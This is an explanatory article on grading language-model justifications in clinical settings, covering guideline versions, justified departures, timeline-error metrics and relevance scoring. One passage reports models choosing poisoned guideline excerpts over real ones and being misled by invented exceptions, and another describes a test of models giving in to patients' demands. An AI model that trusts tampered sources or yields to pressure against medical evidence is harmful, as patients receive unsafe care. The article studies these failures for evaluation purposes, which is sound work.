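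A rubric should name the version of the guideline it uses. The US has a new stroke guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al.), so two raters told only to check "the US stroke guideline" could now use different documents. CPGBench may also include outdated guidelines, because Tan and colleagues excluded those marked as archived but downloaded everything from websites that didn't give a status. A model could then lose marks for following newer advice.

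Training a model on guidelines doesn't solve this. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), which presents one such training method, warns that the resulting models can give fluent but outdated recommendations.

Giving a model the guideline text with the question helps only if the text is sound. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with a real guideline excerpt and a sham copy containing one harmful or misleading change. Asked to choose the more trustworthy excerpt, the models chose the sham 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

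The models rejected 93% of sham excerpts that looked outdated, but these had obvious labels such as "v1.0-archived" and a publication year of 2008, so the result doesn't show that the models would notice old advice without such a label. They did much worse when the content changed, choosing the real excerpt only 54% of the time when the sham applied to the wrong patients and 42% when it lacked a safety warning. The abstract reports higher failure rates for safety changes than the appendix does, so the exact figures are uncertain.

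For many models, the order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. They chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time, so their accuracy was 82.3% when the real excerpt came first and 36.7% when the sham did. Most of the 21 models were small or already dated, and the test had no option for requesting a human check. Still, a justification may accurately quote a bad copy of a guideline, so the grader needs a trusted copy.

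### Scoring a justified departure

Good doctors sometimes depart from guidelines, so a score that treats every departure as an error would penalise good care. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, argues that guidelines set generic standards and don't describe the best treatment for an individual. Expert panels update them infrequently, so clinicians often must reconcile them with newer evidence, their own experience and other guidelines. The paper cites a physician who successfully treated a heart patient by reducing the number of pills, and notes that guidelines rarely offer alternatives for patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed.

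Tan and colleagues regard adherence as a basic requirement, since most guidelines cover common conditions and routine situations. That seems right as a default, but a default needs exceptions. Surveillance is different because its purpose is to count cases in the same way everywhere. For treatment, a rubric could give full marks to a departure if the justification:

- states correctly what the guideline recommends;
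- gives a reason that the grader can verify, such as a fact in the chart or a conflicting guideline;
- explains why the alternative is better for this patient;
- deals with the risk that the recommended treatment was meant to reduce.

Suppose that a guideline recommends adding a drug for a patient with heart disease who already takes nine medicines and often misses doses. A rater could score four invented justifications as follows:

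| Justification for not adding the drug | Score |
|---|---|
| "The guideline recommends this drug to prevent another heart attack. The patient misses about half of the current doses, so simplify the existing medicines first, watch for symptoms, and reconsider the drug in four weeks." | 5 |
| "The patient already takes too many medicines." | 3 |
| "Continue current treatment." | 1 |
| "The guideline exempts patients who take more than eight medicines." (It does not.) | 1 |

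A grader should look up any exception that a justification relies on, because models can be persuaded by false ones. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* added misleading statements to medical questions, and average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Invented exceptions to a rule misled the models 64.1% of the time.

A patient's informed refusal can justify withholding a recommended treatment, but a patient's insistence on an unnecessary scan doesn't make the scan appropriate. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests models with simulated emergency patients who demand care that conflicts with guidelines, using fear, anecdotes, persistence or appeals to authority. The rater needs to read the conversation as well as the justification to tell whether the model had a medical reason or just gave in to pressure.

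When guidelines conflict, the rubric's developers should decide in advance which one applies, usually the one in force where the patient receives care. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* notes that its guidelines come mainly from high-income countries, so they may be a poor standard for a rural clinic elsewhere. If experts would accept either guideline, the rubric should allow either, as long as the justification acknowledges the conflict and explains the choice.

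Reporting justified departures separately from adherence and errors also helps. Many of the thrombectomy "errors" in the stroke study might then count as justified, if the models had explained why they differed from the guideline or if the guideline allowed either choice. GPT-4.1's explanation in the Ewing sarcoma case would not qualify. It raises a real concern, the toxicity of lung radiation, but omits that the guideline suggests considering this treatment for patients whose lung tumours have disappeared.

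## How is timeline accuracy measured, and why do models get timelines wrong?

Many clinical rules depend on time, such as the 4.5-hour limit for giving a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke and the two-day minimum for a central line. A justification can contain the correct rule but use the wrong dates.

### Five kinds of timeline error

In an invented example, a patient has had a pacemaker for years. On 1 June the skin over it turns red, the first sign of an infection. A surgeon replaces the pacemaker on 4 June. The patient has a fever on 10 June, and blood drawn on 12 June grows bacteria. The chart also mentions pneumonia in 2019, which cleared up.

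The hospital counts an infection against an operation if it appears within 90 days and was not already present. This infection was already present, so it doesn't count. A justification could get the timeline wrong in five ways:

| Error | Example | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "The surgeon replaced the pacemaker on 6 June." | 4 June |
| Order | "The skin turned red after the operation." | Before the operation |
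| Interval | "The fever began three weeks after the operation." | Six days |
| Status | "The patient has pneumonia." | Cleared up in 2019 |
| Attribution | "The operation on 4 June caused the infection." | Infection already present |

A wrong date for the redness can reverse the order of events and lead the model to attribute the redness to the wrong operation. But a model can also make that mistake when every date is right, and a date that is two days off may not matter.

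A model can find the right event but still get the interval wrong. In an example from *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test that uses synthetic health records, GPT-5.2 had to compare a patient's resting heart rate during an event with the rate in the 14 days before it, but it counted back from the end of the event instead of the start. For an event lasting from 10 to 20 June, the "before" period would run from 6 to 19 June, mostly during the event.

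Judging status is hard even for experts. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of General Large Language Models in Contextually Assessing Semantic Concepts*, had a nurse and a physician judge whether conditions named in 150 intensive care notes were relevant to the current encounter. The two experts agreed on 76.8% of the conditions. GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models did well where the experts agreed and worse on the rest. Newer systems also make status errors. Human reviewers found 608 temporal errors in 52 notes for *CliniCIRCA* (2026), and 175 of these tied background facts, such as earlier medicines, to the time of admission.

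### Measuring a whole timeline

Researchers usually test timelines by having a model list every event in a text with its time, then comparing the list with a clinician's. Times are in hours from admission, with negative numbers for events before admission. Three measures are common.

The event match rate is the share of the clinician's events that the model also found. The model and the clinician may word the same event differently, so a program converts each phrase into numbers that represent its meaning. It then pairs the closest phrases first, uses each phrase only once, and rejects pairs that are too far apart.

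Concordance is the share of event pairs that the model put in the right order. Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *PMOA-TTS*, a collection of timelines from 124,699 published case reports, define it as:

c = (1/N) Σ 1[(tᵢ − tⱼ)(pᵢ − pⱼ) > 0]

Here t is the clinician's time for an event, p is the model's time, and N is the number of pairs compared. The product is positive when both timelines put the two events in the same order. The formula leaves out any pair whose events have the same time in either timeline.

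The area under the log-time curve (AULTC) measures how far off the times are. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, take the logarithm of each error, so that going from an hour off to a day off costs about as much as going from a day off to two weeks off. They then plot the share of events with an error below each value and measure the area under the curve. This works out as:

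AULTC = 1 − the average of log(1 + s) / log(1 + 8,760)

The error, s, is in hours and is capped at 8,760 (one year). A score of 1 means that every time is exact. An event scores 0.65 if it is a day off, 0.43 if it is a week off, and 0 if it is a year or more off.

The pacemaker patient has four events in June, which make six pairs. Four faulty timelines would score as follows:

| Model's timeline | Match rate | Concordance | AULTC | Conclusion about the operation |
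|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the dates of the redness and the operation | 1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| Puts every event 30 days late | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | Right |
| Dates the redness to the day of the operation | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Unclear |
| Leaves out the redness | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

The first timeline has five of the six pairs in the right order (5/6 = 0.83), but the conclusion depends on the sixth. The second has the lowest AULTC but still leads to the right conclusion, because the order of events and the intervals between them are correct. A model could produce a timeline like this by taking the wrong event as time zero. A reader would still struggle to find the events in the chart because their times are shifted.

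In the third timeline, the deciding pair is tied, so the formula drops it and concordance is 5/5. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, Kendall's tau-b, which subtracts wrongly ordered pairs from correctly ordered ones and penalises ties. Tau-b would give the third timeline 0.91 and the first 0.67. No measure of timing can detect the problem with the fourth timeline, because the event that matters is missing.

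These measures are useful for comparing models, but a justification usually mentions only a few events, so a case-specific checklist suits it better. For the pacemaker patient, the checklist would cover whether the redness came before the operation and, if not, whether it appeared within 90 days.

Some decisions depend on a trend, such as whether a shadow on a lung is growing. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) had language models label each statement about change as improved, no change or worsened. With these labels, "enlarged" and "increased in size" count as the same finding, while an older measure based on matching words gives a lower score when the wording differs. The labels still contain errors. The model they chose, Qwen2.5-32B, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall,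 of 83.8%, and the models they tested were less reliable when a condition had worsened.

### Results on case reports

The first of these studies suggested that models are much better at ordering events than at dating them. Wang and Weiss (2025), in *A Large-Language Model Framework for Relative Timeline Extraction from PubMed Case Reports*, tested GPT-4 and o1-preview on ten reports in which a clinical expert had dated 320 events. OpenAI's o1-preview found 80% of the events, with a concordance of 0.95. But the models' dates were off by at least a week for 10% to 20% of the matched events, and by at least a year for 2% to 7%.

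Both results are possible because many pairs of events in a case report are easy to order. On average, the events in each report fell at only six different times, ranging from the day the patient arrived to years earlier. A model can misdate a childhood illness by two years and still put it before last week's fever.

Noroozizadeh and Weiss tested newer models on case reports about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians dated 3,229 events in 40 reports, and the models scored:

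| Model | Match rate | Concordance | Median error | AULTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.965 | 4 hours | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (compressed version) | 0.79 | 0.892 | 16 hours | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.908 | 24 hours | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.856 | 84 hours | 0.685 |

GPT-5 did very well. Ten events at different times make 45 pairs, so its concordance of 0.965 would mean only one or two pairs in the wrong order. When two clinicians independently dated the events in five other reports, they had a match rate of 0.681, a concordance of 0.912 and an AULTC of 0.811. Since clinicians also disagree with each other, some of GPT-5's remaining errors are probably reasonable differences in interpretation.

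High concordance can also result from missing events. When Noroozizadeh and Weiss removed the worked example from Llama 3.3's prompt, its concordance rose from 0.908 to 0.940, but its match rate fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The model may have left out events that were harder to place.

The models rarely invented events. The team checked 1,517 events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 had extracted from ten reports and found support in the text for all of them. They conclude that the main failure is often assigning the wrong time to a real finding. A grader who checks only that each fact appears somewhere in the chart would miss these errors.

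Case reports are also tidier than charts, because doctors write them for publication. On 20 hospital discharge summaries, the language models in the sepsis study had match rates of only 0.31 to 0.43 and concordances of 0.73 to 0.77. These scores are lower partly because the labelling scheme was different and counted fragments such as section headings as events. The team did not report results for GPT-5 on these summaries, so its high scores may not carry over to hospital notes.

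The reference timeline can be wrong too. Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, cite an earlier study in which chart reviewers agreed on the starting time for a sepsis quality measure in only 36% of cases. In their own test on 100 charts, a small open model disagreed with the human reviewers on ten, and a physician agreed with the model on four of them. In two cases, the reviewers had missed a clear note of suspected infection, which changed the starting time.

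### Long records

Case reports describe one illness, but a patient's record can cover many years. In *TIMER*, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025) built a test from hospital records that cover about three and a half years on average. A language model wrote the questions, most of which need evidence from several dates. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the questions and rated their accuracy at 98 out of 100 on average.

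The published examples of errors come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

- When the question was about a patient's weight over the past year, the model described a gain between June and December 2021. The record continued to January 2023, and the patient had lost weight since then.
- It reported that a patient's hearing loss had improved, although the record showed no improvement.
- It gave a child's height at age 9 as 135.3 cm, which was the measurement from age 8.

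All three answers could mislead a clinician, and two of them use real measurements from the record.

Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric that separately scores whether a model uses the right period, identifies trends, and gets the chronology right. A fourth score, which they acknowledge needs separate validation, covers connecting the patient's course to treatment decisions. The rubric then averages the scores that apply, which can hide a serious error.

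Tests that clinicians write may miss errors about older events. Cui, Unell and colleagues found that 55.3% of the questions in MedAlign, one such test, concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline. Recent events usually matter more, and long records take time to read, but a model could do well on such a test and still misread the record of an operation from five years ago.

### Decisions that depended on the timeline

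The rule for the pacemaker patient comes from *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities* (Basnet, Mull and colleagues, 2026). The study tested GPT-4o at the US Department of Veterans Affairs on notes from 100 procedures on implanted heart devices, 50 of which involved an infection. Staff copied the relevant notes into the system by hand.

GPT-4o correctly decided whether there was an infection in all 100 cases. But it also had to decide whether each infection was related to the procedure, which depended on the dates. According to the abstract, the timing or attribution was wrong in 7 of the 50 infections, which leaves 43 correct. The paper's other figures are slightly lower. GPT-4o built a correct timeline for 42 of the 50, and the reported sensitivity of 82% corresponds to 41.

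With the first prompts, the model identified 43 of 50 procedure dates and 49 of 50 culture dates correctly. More specific instructions improved the procedure dates but could not correct the remaining culture date, because staff outside the Veterans Affairs system had taken the culture and the notes did not include it. Basnet and colleagues appear to have refined the prompts on the same patients, so the error rate on new patients could be higher. Even so, the tool cut review time from about 25 minutes per chart to between 5 and 7, which leaves time for a person to check the timeline.

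Many models had trouble with a much simpler case. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes an informal test by a physician, Peter Farag. In the test case, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a later check-up, she forgot to mention the cough and was prescribed enalapril, a blood pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. The models were asked to identify what triggered the cough and to ask questions until they were confident.

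In one test case, a patient's cough started before she took enalapril, so the drug can't have triggered it. In September 2025, all eight models tested named enalapril as the cause without producing a question first. Farag repeated the test on 13 models in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on every run and Grok 4.20 on some. The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every run.

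This is one case, and Polevikov doesn't report how many times Farag ran most of the models. The prompt also doesn't give enough information to establish the official answer, acid reflux without heartburn. The case is therefore better evidence that models can ignore the order of events than of how often they do.

One of the September answers shows why graders should score attribution separately from dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose", but still attributed the cough to the drug. Its timeline was correct, so a grader who checked only dates and order would have found no error. The answer was logically inconsistent because the facts it stated ruled out its conclusion.

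### Why clinical text is hard to date

A chart rarely gives a date for every event. Clinicians write "three days of fever" or "six months after diagnosis", and the reader has to work out the date from another event. In an example from Noroozizadeh and Weiss, a patient died about six months after a lymphoma diagnosis. The clinician put the death at 4,383 hours and o1-preview put it at 4,368, but Llama 3.3 put it at 1,440, or about two months. Llama 3.3 still placed the death after the other events, so concordance would not reveal the mistake.

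The timing of gradual changes is also ambiguous. One report describes a patient who arrived with a 10-kg weight loss. OpenAI's o1-preview dated the weight loss to a week before admission, while Llama 3.3 dated it to admission. Llama's date would be right if the phrase meant "a history of weight loss". Noroozizadeh and Weiss accept the earlier date under their rules, although they also describe the weight loss as lasting two months.

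The instructions for these studies also contain a timeline error. The example in the prompt describes a man with a three-day history of fever and rash. The explanation places both symptoms four weeks before admission, but the sample answer places them three days before. Neither paper reports whether this affected the results.

The date on a note can differ from the date of the events in it. A doctor finishes a discharge summary after the patient's stay and may mention an outcome before its cause. Clinicians also copy text from older notes, so an old finding can appear under today's date. Kenaston and colleagues included mistakes of this kind in their category of chart context errors in oncology notes, but did not test whether copying caused them.

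He and colleagues suggest that the order of events is harder to recover when a report lacks explicit dates or mentions the same symptom repeatedly. This is plausible, but they did not compare otherwise similar reports with and without these features.

There is better evidence that models make larger timeline errors on events further from the patient's admission. Two studies found this (Wang and Weiss; Noroozizadeh and Weiss), but the finding doesn't show why it happens. Older events often have vaguer dates, and their timing may also take more steps to work out.

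Farag's explanation for the cough case is that the familiar link between enalapril and coughing outweighed the order of events. One test would be to replace enalapril with a blood pressure drug that is not known to cause coughing. If the models then stopped attributing the cough to the drug, the familiar link would be the likely cause of the error. If they attributed it to the new drug just as often, they would probably be misreading the sequence. Polevikov does not report such a test.

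### What has improved timelines

Simply asking a model to check its work can make its timelines worse. When Wang and Weiss asked GPT-4 "are you sure?" twice, its concordance fell from 0.912 to 0.876. The test covered only ten reports, so the drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

More specific feedback had mixed results in CRAFT. He and colleagues used 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination. The model receives a report and a list of symptoms, and has to sort the symptoms into stages from earliest to latest. A second prompt, the verifier, then awards up to five points:

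1. The answer is in a valid format, with the stages in order.
2. Symptoms that the report doesn't mention are in the last group.
3. Each symptom appears exactly once.
4. Symptoms that occurred at about the same time are together.
5. The order of the groups fits the clues in the text.

An answer with at least three points passes. Otherwise the model receives feedback and tries again, for up to four rounds. The table gives the percentage of reports in which every symptom was in the right stage. The last column is for a different opening prompt, before any feedback:

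| Model | No verifier | First round | Last round | Different prompt, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 40.4 |

Without a verifier, three models gained 6 to 9 points between the first and last rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost slightly. However, Llama and MedGemma made almost all of their gains in the first round, before they received any feedback. He et al. attribute these gains to corrected formatting, so they are weak evidence of better reasoning over time.

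GPT-4.1 did benefit from feedback, gaining 8.7 points between the first and last rounds. But with the different opening prompt, it scored nearly as high without feedback. That prompt also gave Claude the highest score in the study, 40.4%, which fell to 35.7% after further rounds with another verifier. He and colleagues suggest that their own verifier's pass mark led Claude to revise answers that were already nearly right.

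These scores look low partly because one misplaced symptom makes the whole report count as a failure. Some of the reference answers may also be too precise. In a published example, the reference answer places a patient's shingles before the memory loss, but the abridged report mentions both under February 2021 without a clear order. GPT-4.1 lost marks for grouping them together.

Training can also help. Cui, Unell and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 questions and answers, each linked to dates in a patient's record. On their own test, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were correct rose from 58.0% to 64.7%, and the share that were complete rose from 34.6% to 46.3%. Qwen2.5 7B improved by less than 2 percentage points on correctness and did not improve on completeness.

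It is unclear why Llama improved. Training on ordinary medical questions raised its correctness by only 1.5 points, but those questions were short, so the larger gain may come from training on long records rather than from the attention to dates. Spreading the training questions evenly over the patient's timeline made little difference, with 64.5% of answers correct, compared with 63.7% when the questions focused on recent events.

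Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose another approach, which is to match events in a patient's notes to timestamped entries elsewhere in the record, such as test results. These entries have precise times but leave out many events that the notes describe with vaguer times. For the pacemaker patient, the record would probably contain exact times for the operation and the blood culture. But the redness, which decides the case, might appear only in a nurse's note, so the model would still have to date it.

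## How is relevance scored, and what do models cite that clinicians would not?

A justification can get every date right and still rest on a poor choice of facts. It may include facts that have no bearing on the decision, leave out facts that do, or both. Precision and recall can measure these faults separately if a grader applies them to facts instead of decisions:

- Precision is the share of the cited facts that matter.
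- Recall is the share of the facts that matter that the justification cites.

Take the central-line patient again. Four facts matter under the surveillance rule, and an invented justification cites three of them along with three others:

| Fact in the chart | Matters under the rule | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Staff placed the line on 3 March | Yes | Yes |
| The line was still in on 8 March | Yes | No |
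| Blood drawn on 8 March grew *Staphylococcus aureus* | Yes | Yes |
| There was no other source of infection | Yes | Yes |
| The patient had a fever | No | Yes |
| The patient has diabetes | No | Yes |
| The patient had a cough last autumn | No | Yes |

Precision is 3/6, or 0.50, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

### Why a single score hides the fault

If a rater gives this justification 3 out of 5 for relevance, the developer can't tell whether the model should cite fewer facts or more. The rubric may also cover only one of these faults, citing too much or citing too little. In the invented rubric for justifications A and B, the descriptions of a 3 and a 1 for relevance mention only unnecessary facts, so it's unclear how a rater should score a justification that leaves out the blood culture.

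The F1 score has a similar problem. It is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A justification that cites two of the four important facts and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. One that cites all four plus four irrelevant facts has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and the same F1. The second wastes some of the reader's time, but the first leaves out facts the reader needs to confirm the decision.

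Measuring recall requires a checklist, which should list facts rather than sentences because charts often repeat the same information. If three notes record the same line insertion, a model that cites any one of them has included that fact.

### ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, an open competition in which research teams test their systems on the same data. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first round. Each system received a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, and an excerpt from the patient's hospital notes with numbered sentences. The system had to write a short answer and cite the sentences that supported it.

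Annotators marked each sentence as essential (the answer must cite it), supplementary (it may) or not relevant (it should not). Strict scoring treats only essential sentences as correct, while lenient scoring also accepts supplementary ones.

In one case, stones and sludge had blocked a patient's bile duct. The patient asked why doctors had recommended ERCP, a procedure that clears the duct through an endoscope, instead of relying on medication. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 were essential, and a sample answer cited 1, 3, 7 and 8, so its strict precision and recall were both 0.50. Lenient scoring also counts sentence 8, which was supplementary, and this raises precision to 0.75.

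Sentence 3 described an antibiotic for the patient's infection. The answer cited it as evidence that medication could not flush out the stones, but the drug was never meant to do that. The answer also left out sentences 5 and 6, which report that the first stent became blocked and the patient needed a second procedure.

Of the 29 teams that took part, 24 described their systems. These are some of the strict scores on the 100 test cases, in percent. The last row is a calculation from the share of sentences that were essential:

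| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMAR, the winning team | 49.6 | 72.0 | 58.8 |
| Neural | 42.8 | 81.0 | 56.0 |
| Organisers' baseline (Llama 3.3 70B with a simple prompt) | 65.3 | 32.8 | 43.7 |
| heiDS | 63.0 | 24.6 | 35.4 |
| Citing every sentence | 25 | 100 | 40 |

Most of the sentences the baseline cited were essential, but it missed two thirds of the essential sentences. Half of the winner's citations were to sentences that weren't essential. A system that cited every sentence would have beaten five of the 24 teams on F1, which is another reason to report precision and recall separately.

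The scores also depend heavily on the annotators. When the organisers revised their preliminary labels, LAMAR's recall rose from 53.6% to 72.0% and its precision fell from 60.6% to 49.6%, probably because the revised labels marked fewer sentences as essential. Small differences between teams therefore mean little. The names of the scores can also mislead, because the organisers call the citation scores "factuality" and use "relevance" for how closely the answer's text resembles a reference text.

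A statement can be supported by the notes and still not be the right one to make. In *UIC at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Arvan, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the claims in GPT-4o's answers against the evidence. The checker found support for 82.0% of the claims, but the GPT-4o system's strict F1 for citations was only 51.6%.

### The 2026 round

In 2026, the organisers made choosing the evidence a separate task, in which systems had to find the smallest set of sentences needed to answer the question. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest strict F1, 63.7%, with a precision of 60.2% and a recall of 67.6%. The system's lenient precision was 77.8%, so about 22% of the sentences it chose were irrelevant, and another 18% were supplementary, which is a much less serious fault.

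The winning system used GPT-4.1, already an older model. The third-place team used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and scored 62.9%, as Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) report in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*. With only 47 test cases, the gap between the two systems is too small to show which is better. The 2026 scores also can't show progress since 2025, because the task and the cases changed.

Systems did much better on a second task, which gave them a clinician's answer and asked them to find the sentences that supported each part of it. The best F1 was 81.5%. This suggests that models are better at finding support for a given statement than at deciding which facts an answer needs, although the second task used a larger set of cases. If so, a model that can cite a source for every sentence may still have chosen the wrong facts to include.

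The balance between precision and recall depends partly on the prompt. In *SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same 20 cases. Asking for an answer with references gave 56.6% precision and 55.8% recall. Asking the model to find the key sentence first and then its supporting context raised precision to 63.1% but lowered recall to 38.4%. A hospital that finds its model's justifications too long or too thin should try changing the prompt before replacing the model.

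### Finding the source in longer records

In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on the discharge summaries of 967 patients. After each multiple-choice question about a patient, the model had to pick the smallest set of note sections that fully supported the answer. The wrong options included sets that covered only part of the answer and sets that added irrelevant sections to the correct ones.

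GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the questions about patients correctly but only 88.4% of those about sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.9% on the questions about patients and 93.2% on those about sources. Across all 24 models, the gap averaged 22 percentage points and was widest for small models.

These scores are higher than those in ArchEHR-QA partly because the task is easier. The model chooses from five options instead of searching the whole text, and has to identify only the section, not the sentence. Some of the remaining gap may come from faulty reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and the medical experts who reviewed them corrected 5.3% of the source answers, compared with 1.3% of the content answers. Only one expert reviewed each patient's questions, so some errors probably remain.

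### Do models and doctors pick the same sentences?

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 physician trainees, all medical students or more senior. The trainees answered exam-style questions about patients and then marked each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The team discarded the labels of trainees who answered wrongly, took a majority vote among the rest, and kept 1,300 questions in which at least one sentence was not highly relevant.

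GPT-4o received the same labelling instructions as the trainees. For three open models, the team used ContextCite, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributed to a model's answer. If the trainees had marked eight sentences as highly relevant, the team took the eight with the highest ContextCite scores and counted how many matched. Agreement with the trainees was:

| Model | Method | Agreement |
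|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | ContextCite | 65.9% |
| Qwen 14B | ContextCite | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | Its own labels | 47.7% |
| Qwen 72B | ContextCite | 44.9% |

These figures are hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. If the trainees had marked 10 of 20 sentences, a random choice of 10 would match half of them on average. GPT-4o's figure also isn't comparable with the others, because it is based on what the model reported as relevant, which can differ from what influenced its answer. ContextCite had to pick as many sentences as the trainees did, so its precision and recall are always equal and can't show whether the other models would cite too much or too little.

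Hao and colleagues then removed every sentence that wasn't highly relevant and asked the questions again. They also tried removing sentences according to the models' choices. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with the full text on four sets of questions, followed by the change in percentage points:

| Who chose the sentences to keep | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full text) | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% |
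| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen 72B | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama 70B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

The paper reports that GPT-4o improved overall from 39.3% to 73.0% with the trainees' choices. But the results in the table, weighted by the number of questions, average 60.7% before the removal and 73.0% after it. The 39.3% appears to be the error rate, so the real gain is about 12 points.

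Part of that gain may come from hints about the answer. The labels came only from trainees who had found the right answer, so they would tend to keep sentences that pointed towards it and drop details that made a wrong option tempting. A doctor who didn't yet know the answer could not filter the case as well.

Hao and colleagues call GPT-4o's labels the least reliable, but on three of the four sets those labels helped GPT-4o about as much as the trainees' labels did. Llama's labels agreed with the trainees' most often but helped GPT-4o less on those three sets. Agreement with clinicians therefore only imperfectly predicts which facts help a model.

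Removing sentences made GPT-4o miss 2.1% to 6.5% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full text, depending on the set, and made Qwen 14B miss 8.8% to 18.5%. The team calls this the "spurious rate", on the theory that the model had relied on information that doesn't matter, but some of the removed sentences may have been useful. The instructions defined low-relevance sentences as ones that might help rule out alternatives, which a good justification often needs to do. Low-relevance text also contained more negative findings, and the central-line rule requires a negative finding, the absence of another source of infection.

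### CLEVER's blinded ratings

Graders can also ask doctors which of two texts is more relevant. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, did this with 500 new test cases. Doctors compared answers from GPT-4o and from medical models without knowing which model had produced each one. For each pair, they could prefer one answer, call the two equal or reject both. The team defined clinical relevance as how meaningful and useful the information is in a clinical context.

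The doctors preferred the small medical model's summaries of patient cases for clinical relevance 48% of the time and GPT-4o's 25% of the time. The small model also led by 12 points in extracting information from notes. They often rated the two models as equal on questions about biomedical research, and the small model did not beat GPT-4o on general medical questions with no accompanying text.

The authors' company, John Snow Labs, made the preferred model. The paper also describes the raters both as external hires and as employees of the organisation. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but an independent team should repeat the comparison.

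The raters' agreement on clinical relevance was poor for a single rater and moderate for the average of several. When they repeated their ratings two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their answers across all the qualities they judged. A preference also doesn't show how a summary fell short on relevance. A doctor might reject it because it omits a key finding or because it buries that finding among others.

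### What a low score may mean

Listing too much is the best-supported of the possible causes. In ArchEHR-QA, several systems found most of the essential sentences but cited many others. The teams' prompts and voting rules also affected how much the systems cited, so the extra citations don't demonstrate caution in the models themselves. For example, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues ran their model five times to match answers to evidence. Requiring a citation to appear in three runs instead of four raised recall by 4.2 points and lowered precision by 2.4.

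There is weaker evidence that models focus on details that stand out but don't matter. Hao and colleagues call this pattern common and give the example of an extreme laboratory value irrelevant to the question, but they don't report how often it happened. A direct test would add an abnormal but irrelevant result to a case and check whether the model cites it.

Generic textbook content is harder to detect with these methods. "Central lines increase the risk of infection" is true, but it would be true of any patient with a line. ArchEHR-QA and *MedPAIR* label only sentences from the case, so neither shows how often models pad their justifications this way. A grader could count the sentences that would still be true if the justification were about a different patient.

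A vague question could also lower the score, because a model may cite a bit of everything when the question doesn't specify what the reader wants. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Grounded Question Answering from Electronic Health Records*, found that models repeated too much of the patient's question instead of using the evidence. This shows that a question's wording can influence the answer, but not that vagueness was the cause. Researchers could test the effect of vagueness by asking a vague and a precise question about the same chart and comparing the facts cited.

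### Relevant to whom?

An auditor checking the central-line patient's classification needs the four facts in the first table, but a doctor treating the infection needs a different set. Suppose the doctor needs eight facts: the culture, the absence of another source, the fever, the diabetes, whether the line is still in, any drug allergies, kidney function, and which antibiotics the bacteria respond to. The same justification cites six facts, four of which are on the doctor's list, so its precision rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and its recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

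The rubric should therefore name the reader and the decision before anyone lists the relevant facts. The intended reader may not be the person who asked the question. In ArchEHR-QA, the questions come from patients, but the annotation instructions in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) specify answers suited to a clinical audience.

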